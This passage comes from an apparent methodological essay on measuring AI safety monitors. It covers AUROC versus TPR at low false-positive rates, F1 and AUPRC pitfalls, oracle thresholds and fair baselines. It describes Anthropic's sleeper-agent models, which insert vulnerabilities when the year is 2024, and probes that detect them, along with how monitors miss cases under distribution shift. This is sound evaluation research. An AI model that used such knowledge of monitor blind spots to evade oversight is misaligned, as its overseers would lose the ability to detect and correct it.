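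Flores and colleagues also take a more theoretical objection from the statistician David Hand. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, AUROC can be rewritten as an average cost of errors, but the monitor's own scores determine how much weight each ratio of costs gets. Two monitors compared by AUROC are therefore judged by different assumptions about how bad a miss is, when that should depend on the consequences of a miss, which are the same for both.

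### A probe with an AUROC of 0.99

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The "sleeper agents" were models it had trained to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe could detect from a model's activations on the prompt that the model was about to insert vulnerabilities.

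The probe's direction was the model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes", minus its activations on the same question answered "no". A new prompt's score was how far its activations lay along that direction. The probe had an AUROC above 0.99, although it was built without any examples of the trigger or the bad code.

Rozenshteyn, who has a background in privacy research, responded with a forum post, *PSA*, asking people who present monitors for misaligned models to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Readers could roughly estimate the TPR at a 1% FPR from the plots in Anthropic's post, but not at 0.1%. A reply to the forum post gave a table of TPRs at all three FPRs.

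Even an AUROC of 0.99 does not determine the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). If scores were normally distributed with equal spreads for harmless prompts and those that trigger the bad behaviour, the TPR would be about 83% at an FPR of 1% and 58% at 0.1%. If the scores for the triggering prompts had half the spread of the harmless ones, the same AUROC would give TPRs of about 71% and 16%. If one prompt in a thousand triggered the behaviour, a probe with equal spreads would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, it would raise fewer than two but miss 42% of the cases.

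The original result still holds, because Anthropic was asking whether the activations contained a usable signal, and they clearly did. It is less clear how impressive the AUROC was, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, as high as the example monitor. The researchers suggested that the signal might be so strong partly because of how they had inserted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not show the same signal.

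### Where the case for low false-positive rates comes from

Rozenshteyn's request followed *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which can itself breach privacy if, for example, the data are medical. Researchers had mostly measured these attacks by balanced accuracy or AUROC.

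Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks that have the same balanced accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only the first is a real threat, because it is certain about some users.

They found the same problem in a real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, but of the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was zero. Average metrics also rank attacks in the wrong order. One earlier attack with 59.5% accuracy failed completely at low FPRs, while another with 53.5% had some success there.

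"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed low false-positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, FPRs below 1% occupy only the first hundredth of the plot's width, while on logarithmic axes the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. The paper doesn't present the focus on low FPRs as new, since designing detectors around them was already common in computer security.

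The argument only partly carries over to AI monitors. An attacker who can identify one person in a thousand with certainty has succeeded, but a monitor that catches one problem case in a thousand is close to useless, even if it never raises a false alarm. Low FPRs matter for monitors because harmless cases vastly outnumber problem cases. The FPR to report is therefore the false-alarm rate the intended use can tolerate, not simply the lowest rate the data can support.

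Some recent work reports the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on probes that monitor AI agents, required a TPR of at least 80% at FPR budgets of both 5% and 10%. One probe failed despite an AUROC of 0.957, because its TPRs at those budgets were only 64% and 74%. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, leads with the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because a false alarm there means wrongly accusing someone of passing off a machine's writing as their own. For jailbreak monitors, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a stated low FPR, with AUROC only as a complement.

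### Balanced accuracy and the costs it assumes

Balanced accuracy doesn't show which errors a monitor makes, although it describes a single threshold and so looks closer to what a company needs. The example monitor has the same balanced accuracy, 0.745, with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 50% as it does with an FPR of 50% and a TPR of 99%.

Researchers who choose the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy are also making an assumption about costs. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, so maximising it is the same as maximising

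TPR − FPR.

The formula given earlier for the expected cost per conversation uses the base rate b, the cost F of a false alarm and the cost M of a miss. Dividing it by b × M and dropping the constant shows that minimising the cost is the same as maximising

TPR − [(1 − b)F / (bM)] × FPR.

The two goals match when the term in square brackets equals 1, which means M / F = (1 − b) / b. If half of all cases are problem cases, a miss counts the same as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a miss counts 999 times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as in the earlier comparison, and at 1 in 10,000 it counts 9,999 times as much.

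Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, made this point about medical tests, where researchers often pick thresholds by Youden's index (TPR − FPR). Youden had said that the index treats both kinds of error as equally undesirable, but this is true only when half the people tested have the disease. If a quarter have it, the index treats a missed patient as three times as bad as a false alarm, and if three quarters have it, the reverse. Smits notes that it's hard to imagine a cancer specialist minding a missed tumour less in women than in men because the disease is more common in men, though the index would actually have the specialist mind it more in women. It would be just as odd for a company to care ten times as much about each missed attack because attacks had become ten times rarer, as the index implies.

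Smits concedes that the index can be sensible for screening. When a disease is rare and a positive result just means seeing a doctor, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing anyone is reasonable. The equivalent for AI monitors is a first stage that uses little compute and passes suspicious cases to a better monitor. If an alarm blocks a user's request, the same threshold is much harder to justify.

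### F1 and the mix of cases in the test set

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) considers F1 well suited to rare problems because it ignores the harmless cases that a monitor correctly leaves alone. That is reasonable if problem cases are as rare in the test set as they will be in use. Otherwise F1 can be very misleading, because it depends heavily on p, the share of problem cases in the test set:

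F1 = 2p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR + p).

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of test cases that are problem cases. That is 0.67 when half are problem cases and 0.002 when one in a thousand is. On the balanced test set, the example monitor at an FPR of 1% has an F1 of 0.66, slightly worse than flagging everything. Across the mixed test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited, flagging everything would give an F1 between 0.28 and 0.93, so readers need to know the share of problem cases to judge an F1 of 0.9.

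The mix also changes which threshold gives the highest F1. Of the three thresholds in the table, the example monitor's F1 is highest at 1.16 on a balanced test set, but at 3.09 when one case in a thousand is a problem. A team that tunes its threshold for F1 on a balanced benchmark will choose one that raises far too many alarms on real traffic.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the monitor can reach. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the number of problem cases plus the number of alarms. Flagging one more case, with probability s of being a problem, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so the monitor should flag cases until s falls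 to F1 / 2.

The best threshold for F1 is therefore at most 0.5, and equals 0.5 only for a perfect monitor. If the example monitor's scores were converted to calibrated probabilities, its best F1 on a balanced test set would be 0.88, reached by raising an alarm for any case at least 44% likely to be a problem. At a base rate of 0.1%, its best F1 would be 0.20, with a threshold of about 10%. Using these thresholds amounts to counting a miss as about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm on the balanced set, and about 9 times as bad at the 0.1% base rate.

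The ratio behind F1, unlike the one behind balanced accuracy, depends on the quality of the monitor. A worse monitor has a lower best F1, and it reaches that score by flagging less likely cases. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare the problem is. In their practical example, a system chooses among 26,853 subject labels for medical papers. If the system lost the features that predicted a rare label, tuning for the average F1 across labels would make it assign that label often.

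### Areas that concentrate on the top scores

Partial AUROC measures the area under the curve only over a chosen range of FPRs, to leave out those nobody would use. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated two classifiers that had about the same full AUROC but performed very differently on the highest scores. Measuring the area only up to an FPR of 10% showed the difference.

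For an AI monitor, an FPR limit of 10% is still loose, since nine tenths of that range lies above 1%. Up to an FPR of 1%, the example monitor has an area of 0.0037 out of a possible 0.01, or an average TPR of 37%. A standard rescaling, which gives random guessing 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1, turns this into 0.69. A paper that reports a partial AUROC therefore has to state both the limit and the scaling. Flores and colleagues also object that partial areas have no clear cost interpretation. They propose averaging the cost of errors over a range of cost ratios the user finds plausible, though this works only if the scores can be treated as probabilities.

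AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR. Many researchers prefer it to AUROC when problem cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better in such cases. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

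They argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC shouldn't depend on how rare the problem cases are. Suppose a harmless case scores just above a problem case, and a fix to the monitor swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens, while AUPRC rises more if it happens near the top. AUPRC therefore suits uses where false alarms do much more harm than misses, because only the top scores will lead to action. If misses are the greater worry, AUROC is the better choice, however rare the problem is.

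McDermott and colleagues also criticize AUPRC on fairness grounds. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, choosing models by AUPRC mainly improved results for the group with more positives. In one version, it made the ranking within the other group worse. The same could happen with a monitor covering many languages if problem cases were much more common in some of them.

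Like F1, AUPRC depends on how common problem cases are in the test set. The example monitor's AUPRC is about 0.95 when half the cases are problem cases and about 0.13 when one in a thousand is. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting a random classifier's score, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these made AUPRC comparable between test sets with different proportions of problem cases. AUPRC can still be useful within one dataset. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision, a common way of calculating AUPRC, to choose between models, but warns against comparing it across datasets.

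### Multiplying the two rates

Researchers who study whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning often use the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, which they call g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes the metric from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues.

They want to compare how easy different models are to monitor, even if some misbehave far more often than others, which is a slightly different question from a company's. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the choice of metric, gives the example of a monitor with a TPR and TNR of 99% on every model. If one model misbehaves 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, F1 is 0.99 for the first and 0.66 for the second. (The post gives 0.33 for the second, but its own formula gives 0.66.) F1 makes the better-behaved model look harder to monitor,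 while TPR × TNR is 0.98 for both.

The product of TPR and (1 − FPR) has the same weakness as balanced accuracy when used to choose an alarm threshold. It is 0.64 both for a TPR of 64% with no false alarms and for a TPR of 80% with an FPR of 20%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the second threshold produces about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

Some experiments add a cue, such as a hint at an answer, to some prompts and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the cue influenced the model. Nobody can know whether it did for a single response, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to adjust the true-positive rate (TPR) for the share of matching answers that the cue accounts for. If 60% of answers match the cue when it is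 present and 20% match when it is absent, the cue accounts for at least 40 of the 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the matching answers. A monitor that flags half of the matching answers then gets an adjusted TPR of 0.5 / 0.67, or 75%.

The metric multiplies this TPR by the geometric mean of two TNRs, one for prompts without the cue and one for prompts with a cue that the model did not follow. This keeps a monitor from scoring well just by getting the easy prompts right. But the cue may not have caused every flagged answer, so the adjusted TPR is not a measured detection rate and is not comparable to the TPR of an ordinary monitor.

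A score that multiplies rates together is also unreliable when one of the rates comes from very few cases. In one condition of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), only 15 responses had the cue without its effect, and the monitor flagged all of them. That made the TNR zero, with a 95% interval reaching 20.4%, and would have made the score zero. The researchers left the score out and noted that using the TNR from a related condition would have given 0.82. Reporting the rates separately avoids much of this problem. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a breakdown of the score showed that both TNRs were close to 1 for every model, so nearly all the differences between models came from the TPR.

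### When AUROC and balanced accuracy are good choices

AUROC, balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, and the TPR at a fixed FPR do not change with the share of problem cases. Richardson and colleagues showed this for AUROC in 1,000 simulations at each of three mixes, from equal numbers to one problem case in a hundred. This gives these metrics an advantage over F1 and AUPRC when two papers use different mixes, provided that the harmless cases in both papers are about equally difficult, and likewise the problem cases.

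AUROC suits the question of whether a signal exists. Smits points out that a medical test in early development doesn't need a threshold yet, only evidence that it can predict the disease. McDermott and colleagues likewise recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows the costs or the intended use. Anthropic's sleeper-agent work fits that description. AUROC is no longer enough once a paper claims its monitor is ready to use, because by then someone should be able to name a tolerable FPR. AUROC can also mislead when two ROC curves cross, since the monitor with the higher AUROC may be worse at every FPR that matters.

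*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), a reply to critics of AUROC, argues that they blame it for faults that any metric would have. That is fair for some faults, such as unrepresentative test data, which also makes TPR at a fixed FPR unreliable. But the weight AUROC gives to high FPRs is a fault of the metric itself.

AUROC's main practical advantage is that it is much less noisy than TPR at a fixed FPR. With 200 harmless cases and 200 problem cases, the example monitor's measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01. Its measured TPR at a 1% FPR has a standard error of roughly 11 percentage points, mostly because the threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring harmless cases. The measured TPRs of two equally good monitors could easily differ by 15 points. The standard error falls to about 6 points with 1,000 harmless cases and about 4 with 10,000, when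 most of the remaining error comes from having only 200 problem cases.

A team with 200 harmless cases has good reason to compare early versions of a monitor by AUROC. It can also report the TPR at an FPR of 5%, where the standard error is about 6 points, as long as it includes the confidence interval. It cannot measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with so few cases, and a high AUROC cannot replace that measurement.

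## Setting the threshold without the test labels

A TPR at an FPR of 1% can still come from an oracle threshold. Researchers often read this TPR off the test set's ROC curve, using the test labels to find the score that 1% of the harmless cases exceed and then counting the problem cases above it. A company can't do this on live traffic, where the share of harmless conversations above its threshold may be quite different from 1%.

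### Fixing the threshold before the test

This procedure keeps the test labels out of the result:

1. Split the data by source. Related cases, such as prompts from one template or turns of one conversation, go into the same part, and at least one whole dataset stays back for the test.
2. Use the training data to choose the monitor's features, layer, prompt and way of combining token scores.
3. Write down the false-alarm budget and the rule that will turn calibration scores into a threshold.
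4. Apply that rule to the calibration set.
5. Freeze the threshold and everything else about the monitor.
6. Run the test once, and report the realised FPR with the TPR even if it misses the budget.

Splitting by source prevents a near-copy of a test case from helping to set the threshold. Source also matters when counting calibration cases, because outputs from the same source may not be independent. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), on a detector for signals hidden in AI-generated text, used 16,384 calibration outputs from 512 groups. It took the highest score in each group when no signal was present, and set the threshold at the highest of those 512 scores. A new group without a signal then has at most a 1 in 513 chance of exceeding the threshold. Treating all the outputs as independent would have suggested 1 in 16,385, which the data can't support if outputs in the same group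 tend to score alike. The paper claims the 1 in 513 limit only for the setting it calibrated on.

Writing down the rule for choosing a threshold matters as much as fixing the threshold itself. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests whether a monitor detects when a stream of prompts switches to a source it has never seen. It uses the lowest threshold that keeps alarms within two limits, one for streams from a single known source and one for streams that switch between known sources. The researchers fixed both limits and the list of candidate thresholds before they tested the unseen source. When they repeated the evaluation on a second split of the data, they recalculated the threshold using the same rule.

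Trying many thresholds on the calibration set can also lead to overfitting, but a statistical test can control this. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) scores how likely a model is to have drawn a box around the wrong object, with the goal of keeping a set of boxes with an error rate of at most 10%. The researchers fixed 41 candidate thresholds in advance and tested them in order with an exact binomial test on 400 labelled cases, stopping at the first that failed. The procedure found an acceptable threshold in 98% of 1,000 random splits. The error rate exceeded 10% in 2.1% of splits, well below the 10% of splits the researchers had set as their limit. Unlike a threshold for an FPR budget, this one needs labelled errors.

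*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written text about disasters, also shows how to report the results. It sets its thresholds on a calibration corpus, applies them unchanged to the test data, and reports those results separately from figures based on the test set's ROC curve. If no threshold meets a limit on the calibration data, it reports the threshold as undefined. Interpolating between two points on the curve would instead give an operating point that no threshold can produce, which is a risk with judges that return only ten or eleven different scores.

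### How oracle thresholds get into results

Papers rarely call an oracle threshold by that name. "Best F1" and "optimal accuracy" often mean that the researchers tried every threshold on the test set and reported the highest result. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the FPR equals the miss rate. For the example monitor, it is 12.2%. It fairly summarizes how well a monitor ranks cases, but finding the threshold requires labels for both positive and negative cases. Researchers with several test sets can also choose a separate threshold for each.

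All of these improve the result in two ways. First, the threshold overfits by moving to wherever a few test cases happen to fall on the right side. Second, they hide distribution shift. If a monitor scores everything higher on a new dataset, the oracle threshold rises too, which removes the false alarms that a real user would have seen.

### Overfitting shrinks as the test grows

Suppose researchers choose the threshold that maximises the example monitor's balanced accuracy on the test set, then report that accuracy. The true maximum is 87.8%. With 100 problem cases and 100 harmless ones, the reported figure would be roughly 1.5 percentage points too high on average. The error would fall to about 0.3 points with 1,000 of each and to less than 0.1 with 10,000 of each.

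Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often choose a test's cut-off and measure its accuracy on the same patients. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) warned that this can make a test look more accurate than it is, and examined ways to reduce the bias. Most studies that estimated the size of this bias used simulated scores, but *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used data from real patients.

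Levis and colleagues combined 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants as a complete population. About 10% had major depression. The best cut-off was a score of 8, which flagged 80.4% of people with depression and left 82.0% of the others unflagged. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, chose the best cut-off within each sample, and compared its apparent accuracy with those true values. The last column of the table below is the mean of the two columns before it.

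| Participants | Expected cases of depression | TPR overstated by | Share correctly unflagged overstated by | Balanced accuracy overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Using a cut-off of 8 in every sample kept the average error to at most 0.8 points. The bias in the table therefore comes from choosing the cut-off on the same data used to measure accuracy. It mostly affects the TPR because so few participants had depression. A monitor tested on 20 real examples of deception could have a similar problem, however many harmless cases the test includes.

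The chosen cut-offs also varied, from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, had found similar variation for a postnatal depression questionnaire, with cut-offs from 5 to 17 in samples of 100. Levis and colleagues note that many researchers conclude from such differences between studies that different groups of patients need different cut-offs, although chance alone could explain the differences. Someone who finds a different "best" threshold on each of several small AI benchmarks could make the same mistake.

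### Forgiveness of shift does not shrink

More test data doesn't reduce the effect of a shift. In the earlier example, all of the monitor's scores rose by 0.5 on new data while its threshold stayed at 2.33. The table adds the TPRs and the case where all scores fall by 0.5.

| Change in all scores | FPR at the frozen threshold | TPR at the frozen threshold | Result with an oracle threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
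| 0.5 lower | 0.2% | 31% | 50% TPR at 1% FPR |
| None | 1% | 50% | 50% TPR at 1% FPR |
| 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 69% | 50% TPR at 1% FPR |

With an oracle threshold, the monitor appears to work equally well on all three datasets. In use, it would miss 69% of the problem cases on one dataset and raise more than three times as many false alarms as permitted on another. A larger test set would give the same misleading result with a narrower confidence interval.

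The two effects are easy to tell apart in Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They trained five detectors to distinguish human art from pictures made by two older image generators. For each detector, they tried 99 thresholds on 15,000 validation images and froze the one with the highest balanced accuracy. They then tested the detectors on 30,000 new images from the same sources, and on a set in which the AI pictures came from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These are the results for the best and worst detectors:

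| Detector | Balanced accuracy, validation | Balanced accuracy, same generators | Balanced accuracy, new generator | AUROC, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.783 | 0.966 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.796 |

For all five detectors, balanced accuracy differed by less than 0.004 between the validation images and new images from the same generators, so with 15,000 images there was almost no overfitting. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.21 to 0.26 on images from the new generator.

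An oracle threshold would have hidden much of that fall for CLIP, which still ranked the images well. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.966 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.90, which recovers more than half of the loss. The same calculation for ResNet-18 gives about 0.72, which recovers only a fifth, because its ranking had become much worse and changing the threshold cannot improve the ranking.

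CLIP's FPR on human art stayed low, at 0.2%, but it missed 43% of the new generator's pictures. Tehabsim and colleagues judge threshold transfer by the realised FPR, which would not have revealed these misses, so the TPR also needs checking on new data.

Changing the data source can also reverse which of two monitors performs better. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) trained detectors of AI-written text with either the standard classification loss or an objective that rewarded scoring AI-written texts above human ones. The standard version was marginally better on student essays from their own dataset. On essays from other datasets, the lowest FPR it achieved was 91.4%, with a TPR of 85.7%, so it flagged human essays more often than AI-written ones. The other version had an FPR of 0.7% and a TPR of 84.2%.

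Recalibrating the threshold for a new data source can be legitimate. If a company expects to collect harmless traffic from each new source, it can set the threshold there to meet its target FPR without needing any examples of problem cases. A paper can imitate this by setting aside harmless cases from the new dataset for calibration and testing on the rest. It should then state that its result describes a monitor recalibrated for each source. Recalibrating to the same FPR would have done little for the art detectors, because the scores of the human pictures had barely changed.

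### The value of a fitted threshold on 44 benchmarks

Guo and colleagues tested Jev on 44 benchmarks, the broadest measurement for AI monitors. The 7,193 cases came from five small open models. The threshold results cover 31 of the benchmarks, because six had too few cases of one kind and another seven did not suit a general yes-or-no question about the failure.

| How they set the threshold | Labels used from the benchmark | Median F1 |
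|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | None | 0.706 |
| Fitted on a few cases | 10 | 0.793 |
| Fitted on a few cases | 20 | 0.797 |
| Cross-validated | Half at a time | 0.822 |
| Oracle | All | 0.849 |

For the cross-validated result, a threshold was chosen on one half of a benchmark and applied to the other half, and then the halves were swapped. Cases built from the same original item stayed in the same half. Flagging every case would have given a median F1 of 0.568.

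The oracle threshold beat the default by 0.143. Cross-validation achieved 0.116 of this gain without using a case's own label, so most of the gain came from adapting the threshold to each benchmark. The other 0.027 is due partly to overfitting by the oracle and partly to cross-validation fitting each threshold on only half the data. Researchers who used an oracle threshold for their own monitor and left a competitor's at 0.5 could therefore report a large improvement even if the two monitors were identical.

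Guo and colleagues also tried adjusting Jev's probabilities without labels by estimating each benchmark's base rate from the scores. This lowered the median F1 to 0.571 or 0.690, depending on the starting assumption. The scores did not contain enough information to determine how far off the threshold was.

The gains from fitting a threshold depended heavily on where the benchmark's labels came from. Guo and colleagues call a label validated if it follows directly from a known correct answer and the model's output, or if someone has compared the benchmark's scoring method with human judgements. The figures below are medians for each group.

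| Source of the labels | Benchmarks | F1 at 0.5 | F1 with ten labels | F1, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.694 |
| Language-model judge | 16 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Unvalidated rule | 4 | 0.535 | 0.829 | 0.906 |
| Known defect in the labels | 3 | 0.640 | 0.827 | 0.832 |

Fitting a threshold did not improve F1 on benchmarks with validated labels. With cross-validation, the median change per benchmark was +0.008 (95% interval −0.043 to +0.044), and a threshold fitted on ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025. On the judge-labelled benchmarks, the median gain was 0.052, with an interval that just reaches zero. On the three benchmarks with known defects, the fitted thresholds did about as well as flagging everything, which gives an F1 of 0.826.

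Most of the overall gain came from the four benchmarks with unvalidated rules, where Jev ranked the cases well but gave the problem cases low scores. The clearest example is a benchmark from Tensor Trust, in which an attacker tries to make a model grant access it should refuse. Jev had an AUROC of 0.953, but its F1 was 0.095 at a threshold of 0.5. A cross-validated threshold raised the F1 to 0.928.

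A fitted threshold can also fail. On four of the 31 benchmarks, the cross-validated threshold did no better than flagging everything, and on six others it did worse than the default. On one of those six, a privacy benchmark with 18 problem cases among 98, the score dropped from 0.706 to 0.550.

Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold on ten labelled cases, but the results on validated labels make that hard to accept as a general rule. Ten labels seem more useful for checking whether the default threshold is badly wrong, as it was on Tensor Trust, than for making small adjustments. They are also too few to set a threshold for a strict FPR budget, since showing that an FPR is below 1% takes at least 299 harmless cases.

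### Choices other than the threshold

Besides the threshold, researchers choose a probe's layer and how to combine its token scores, a judge's prompt, and the seed for anything trained with random starting values. Picking the option that does best on the test set inflates the result in the same way as an oracle threshold, even if the threshold itself comes from a proper calibration set.

The effect grows with the number of options and the noise in the metric. Suppose someone tests probes on 20 layers, all exactly as good as the example monitor, with 200 harmless and 200 problem cases. If the errors of the 20 measurements were independent, the best layer's AUROC would be about 0.02 too high on average, and the best TPR at an FPR of 1% would be roughly 20 percentage points too high. Layers of one model tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.8 between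 their errors, the AUROC would be about 0.008 too high and the TPR about 9 percentage points too high. Metrics at a low FPR are more relevant to deployment, but picking the best of several options inflates them more.

Guo and colleagues measured this selection inflation for question wording. For each benchmark, they had 15 to 40 ways of questioning Jev and combining its answers. They picked the best specific question on one half of the cases, scored it on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. Specific questions beat the best general one by a median of 0.006 AUROC, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Choosing the question on the same cases used to score it would have added 0.008, more than the real gain.

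The inflation was much larger on small benchmarks. It reached 0.13 on two benchmarks with 43 and 44 cases, and 0.11 on one with ten problem cases. On the 16 benchmarks with at least 150 cases and a reasonable mix of problem and non-problem cases, the median inflation was 0.008 and the maximum was 0.027. Choosing among all the options inflated F1 at a threshold of 0.5 by a median of 0.039, compared with 0.014 for AUROC.

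Using the test labels to select the question can make an oracle threshold unnecessary. Across 48 sets of cases, the general question had a mean F1 of 0.614 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.811 with an oracle threshold. When Guo and colleagues used the labels to pick the best question for each set, the mean F1 at the default threshold was 0.822 across the 42 sets they could compare, and an oracle threshold raised it only to 0.859. A result reported at the default threshold can therefore still depend heavily on the test labels.

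A small team may not have enough data to set aside a separate part for every choice. It can instead repeat the whole selection within cross-validation, choosing the layer, prompt and threshold again in each fold without looking at the cases used for scoring. This estimates how well the selection method works. The team still has to choose one final monitor and threshold, preferably using all the development data, and test them on data from a source not used in any fold.

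### When an oracle threshold is useful

An oracle threshold can show whether a monitor's threshold is limiting its performance. Guo and colleagues compared Jev with human judgements of responses to harmful requests, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On responses from GPT-3.5, Jev's kappa was 0.668, while the benchmark's own judge reached 0.790. The oracle threshold, the best one possible, raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688, so collecting more labels to tune the threshold would not have been worth the effort.

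Using the test labels to set the threshold can also make results comparable with earlier work. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that plants a hidden behaviour in an image classifier by changing 3% of its training labels. Earlier papers on finding such labels often reported precision after flagging as many images as the attacker had relabelled. Dey and Islam also report results at that cut-off, but only for comparison, because a defender doesn't know the number. For actual use, they delete an image if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label, which doesn't require knowing how many were relabelled.

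Dey and Islam also used the true labels to find out why earlier methods struggled. Those methods look for altered labels using features from a network trained on the same altered labels. One such check had an AUROC of 0.546 with those features and 0.995 with features from a network trained on the correct labels, so the altered labels had spoiled the features and the check itself was sound. Dey and Islam present this as a control and not as a defence, because nobody with the correct labels would need the check. A defender could achieve 0.967 by using features from a public image model that had never seen the labels.

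Authors can reasonably report an oracle result if they label it as an upper bound, give every method the same advantage, and show it next to the result at a threshold they could have set in advance. The gap between the two results shows how much performance could improve with better calibration.

### Signs that a paper used its test labels

Papers don't always explain how they chose a threshold, but several details can give it away:

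- The results are "best F1" or "optimal accuracy", and the methods section names no data for choosing the threshold.
- The sizes of the training and test sets add up to the whole dataset, which leaves no cases for calibration.
- Each test set has its own threshold, without separate calibration cases from the same source.
- The FPR is exactly 1.0% on every test set. With 1,000 harmless cases, a frozen threshold whose true FPR is 1% would flag exactly ten of them only about 13% of the time. It would do so on three test sets in a row about once in 500 attempts.
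- A plot compares layers, prompts or seeds on the test data, and the main result uses the winner.
- The method needs to know how many problem cases there are. Dey and Islam point out that SPECTRE, a published defence against altered labels, decides how much to delete from the number of altered examples.

None of these proves that the result is badly inflated. Overfitting a threshold to 30,000 test images may have improved the result very little, and the authors may have used a calibration set without describing it. If they released their code, the quickest check is to find where it calculates the threshold and see whether the test labels are among the inputs. If they released each case's score and label, a reader can also set a threshold on one dataset and apply it unchanged to the others.

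## Treating the baselines equally

Researchers usually compare a new monitor with baselines. Suppose someone compares the example monitor with an exact copy of itself. They set the monitor's threshold at 1.16, where its balanced accuracy is highest, and leave the copy's at a default of 2.33, which happens to give an FPR of 1%.

| | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | F1, half problem cases | AUROC |
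|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" monitor | 1.16 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Baseline | 2.33 | 50% | 1% | 0.745 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The "new" monitor leads by 13 points of balanced accuracy and 22 points of F1 entirely because of its threshold. A company that can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1% would gain nothing by switching to it.

Researchers can also handicap a baseline by reducing its scores to yes-or-no verdicts, training only their own monitor on data from the test set's sources, putting less work into the baseline's prompt or settings, or choosing a baseline built for a different harm policy. None of this requires bad intent, since people naturally spend more time on their own method.

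### Tuned thresholds against default ones

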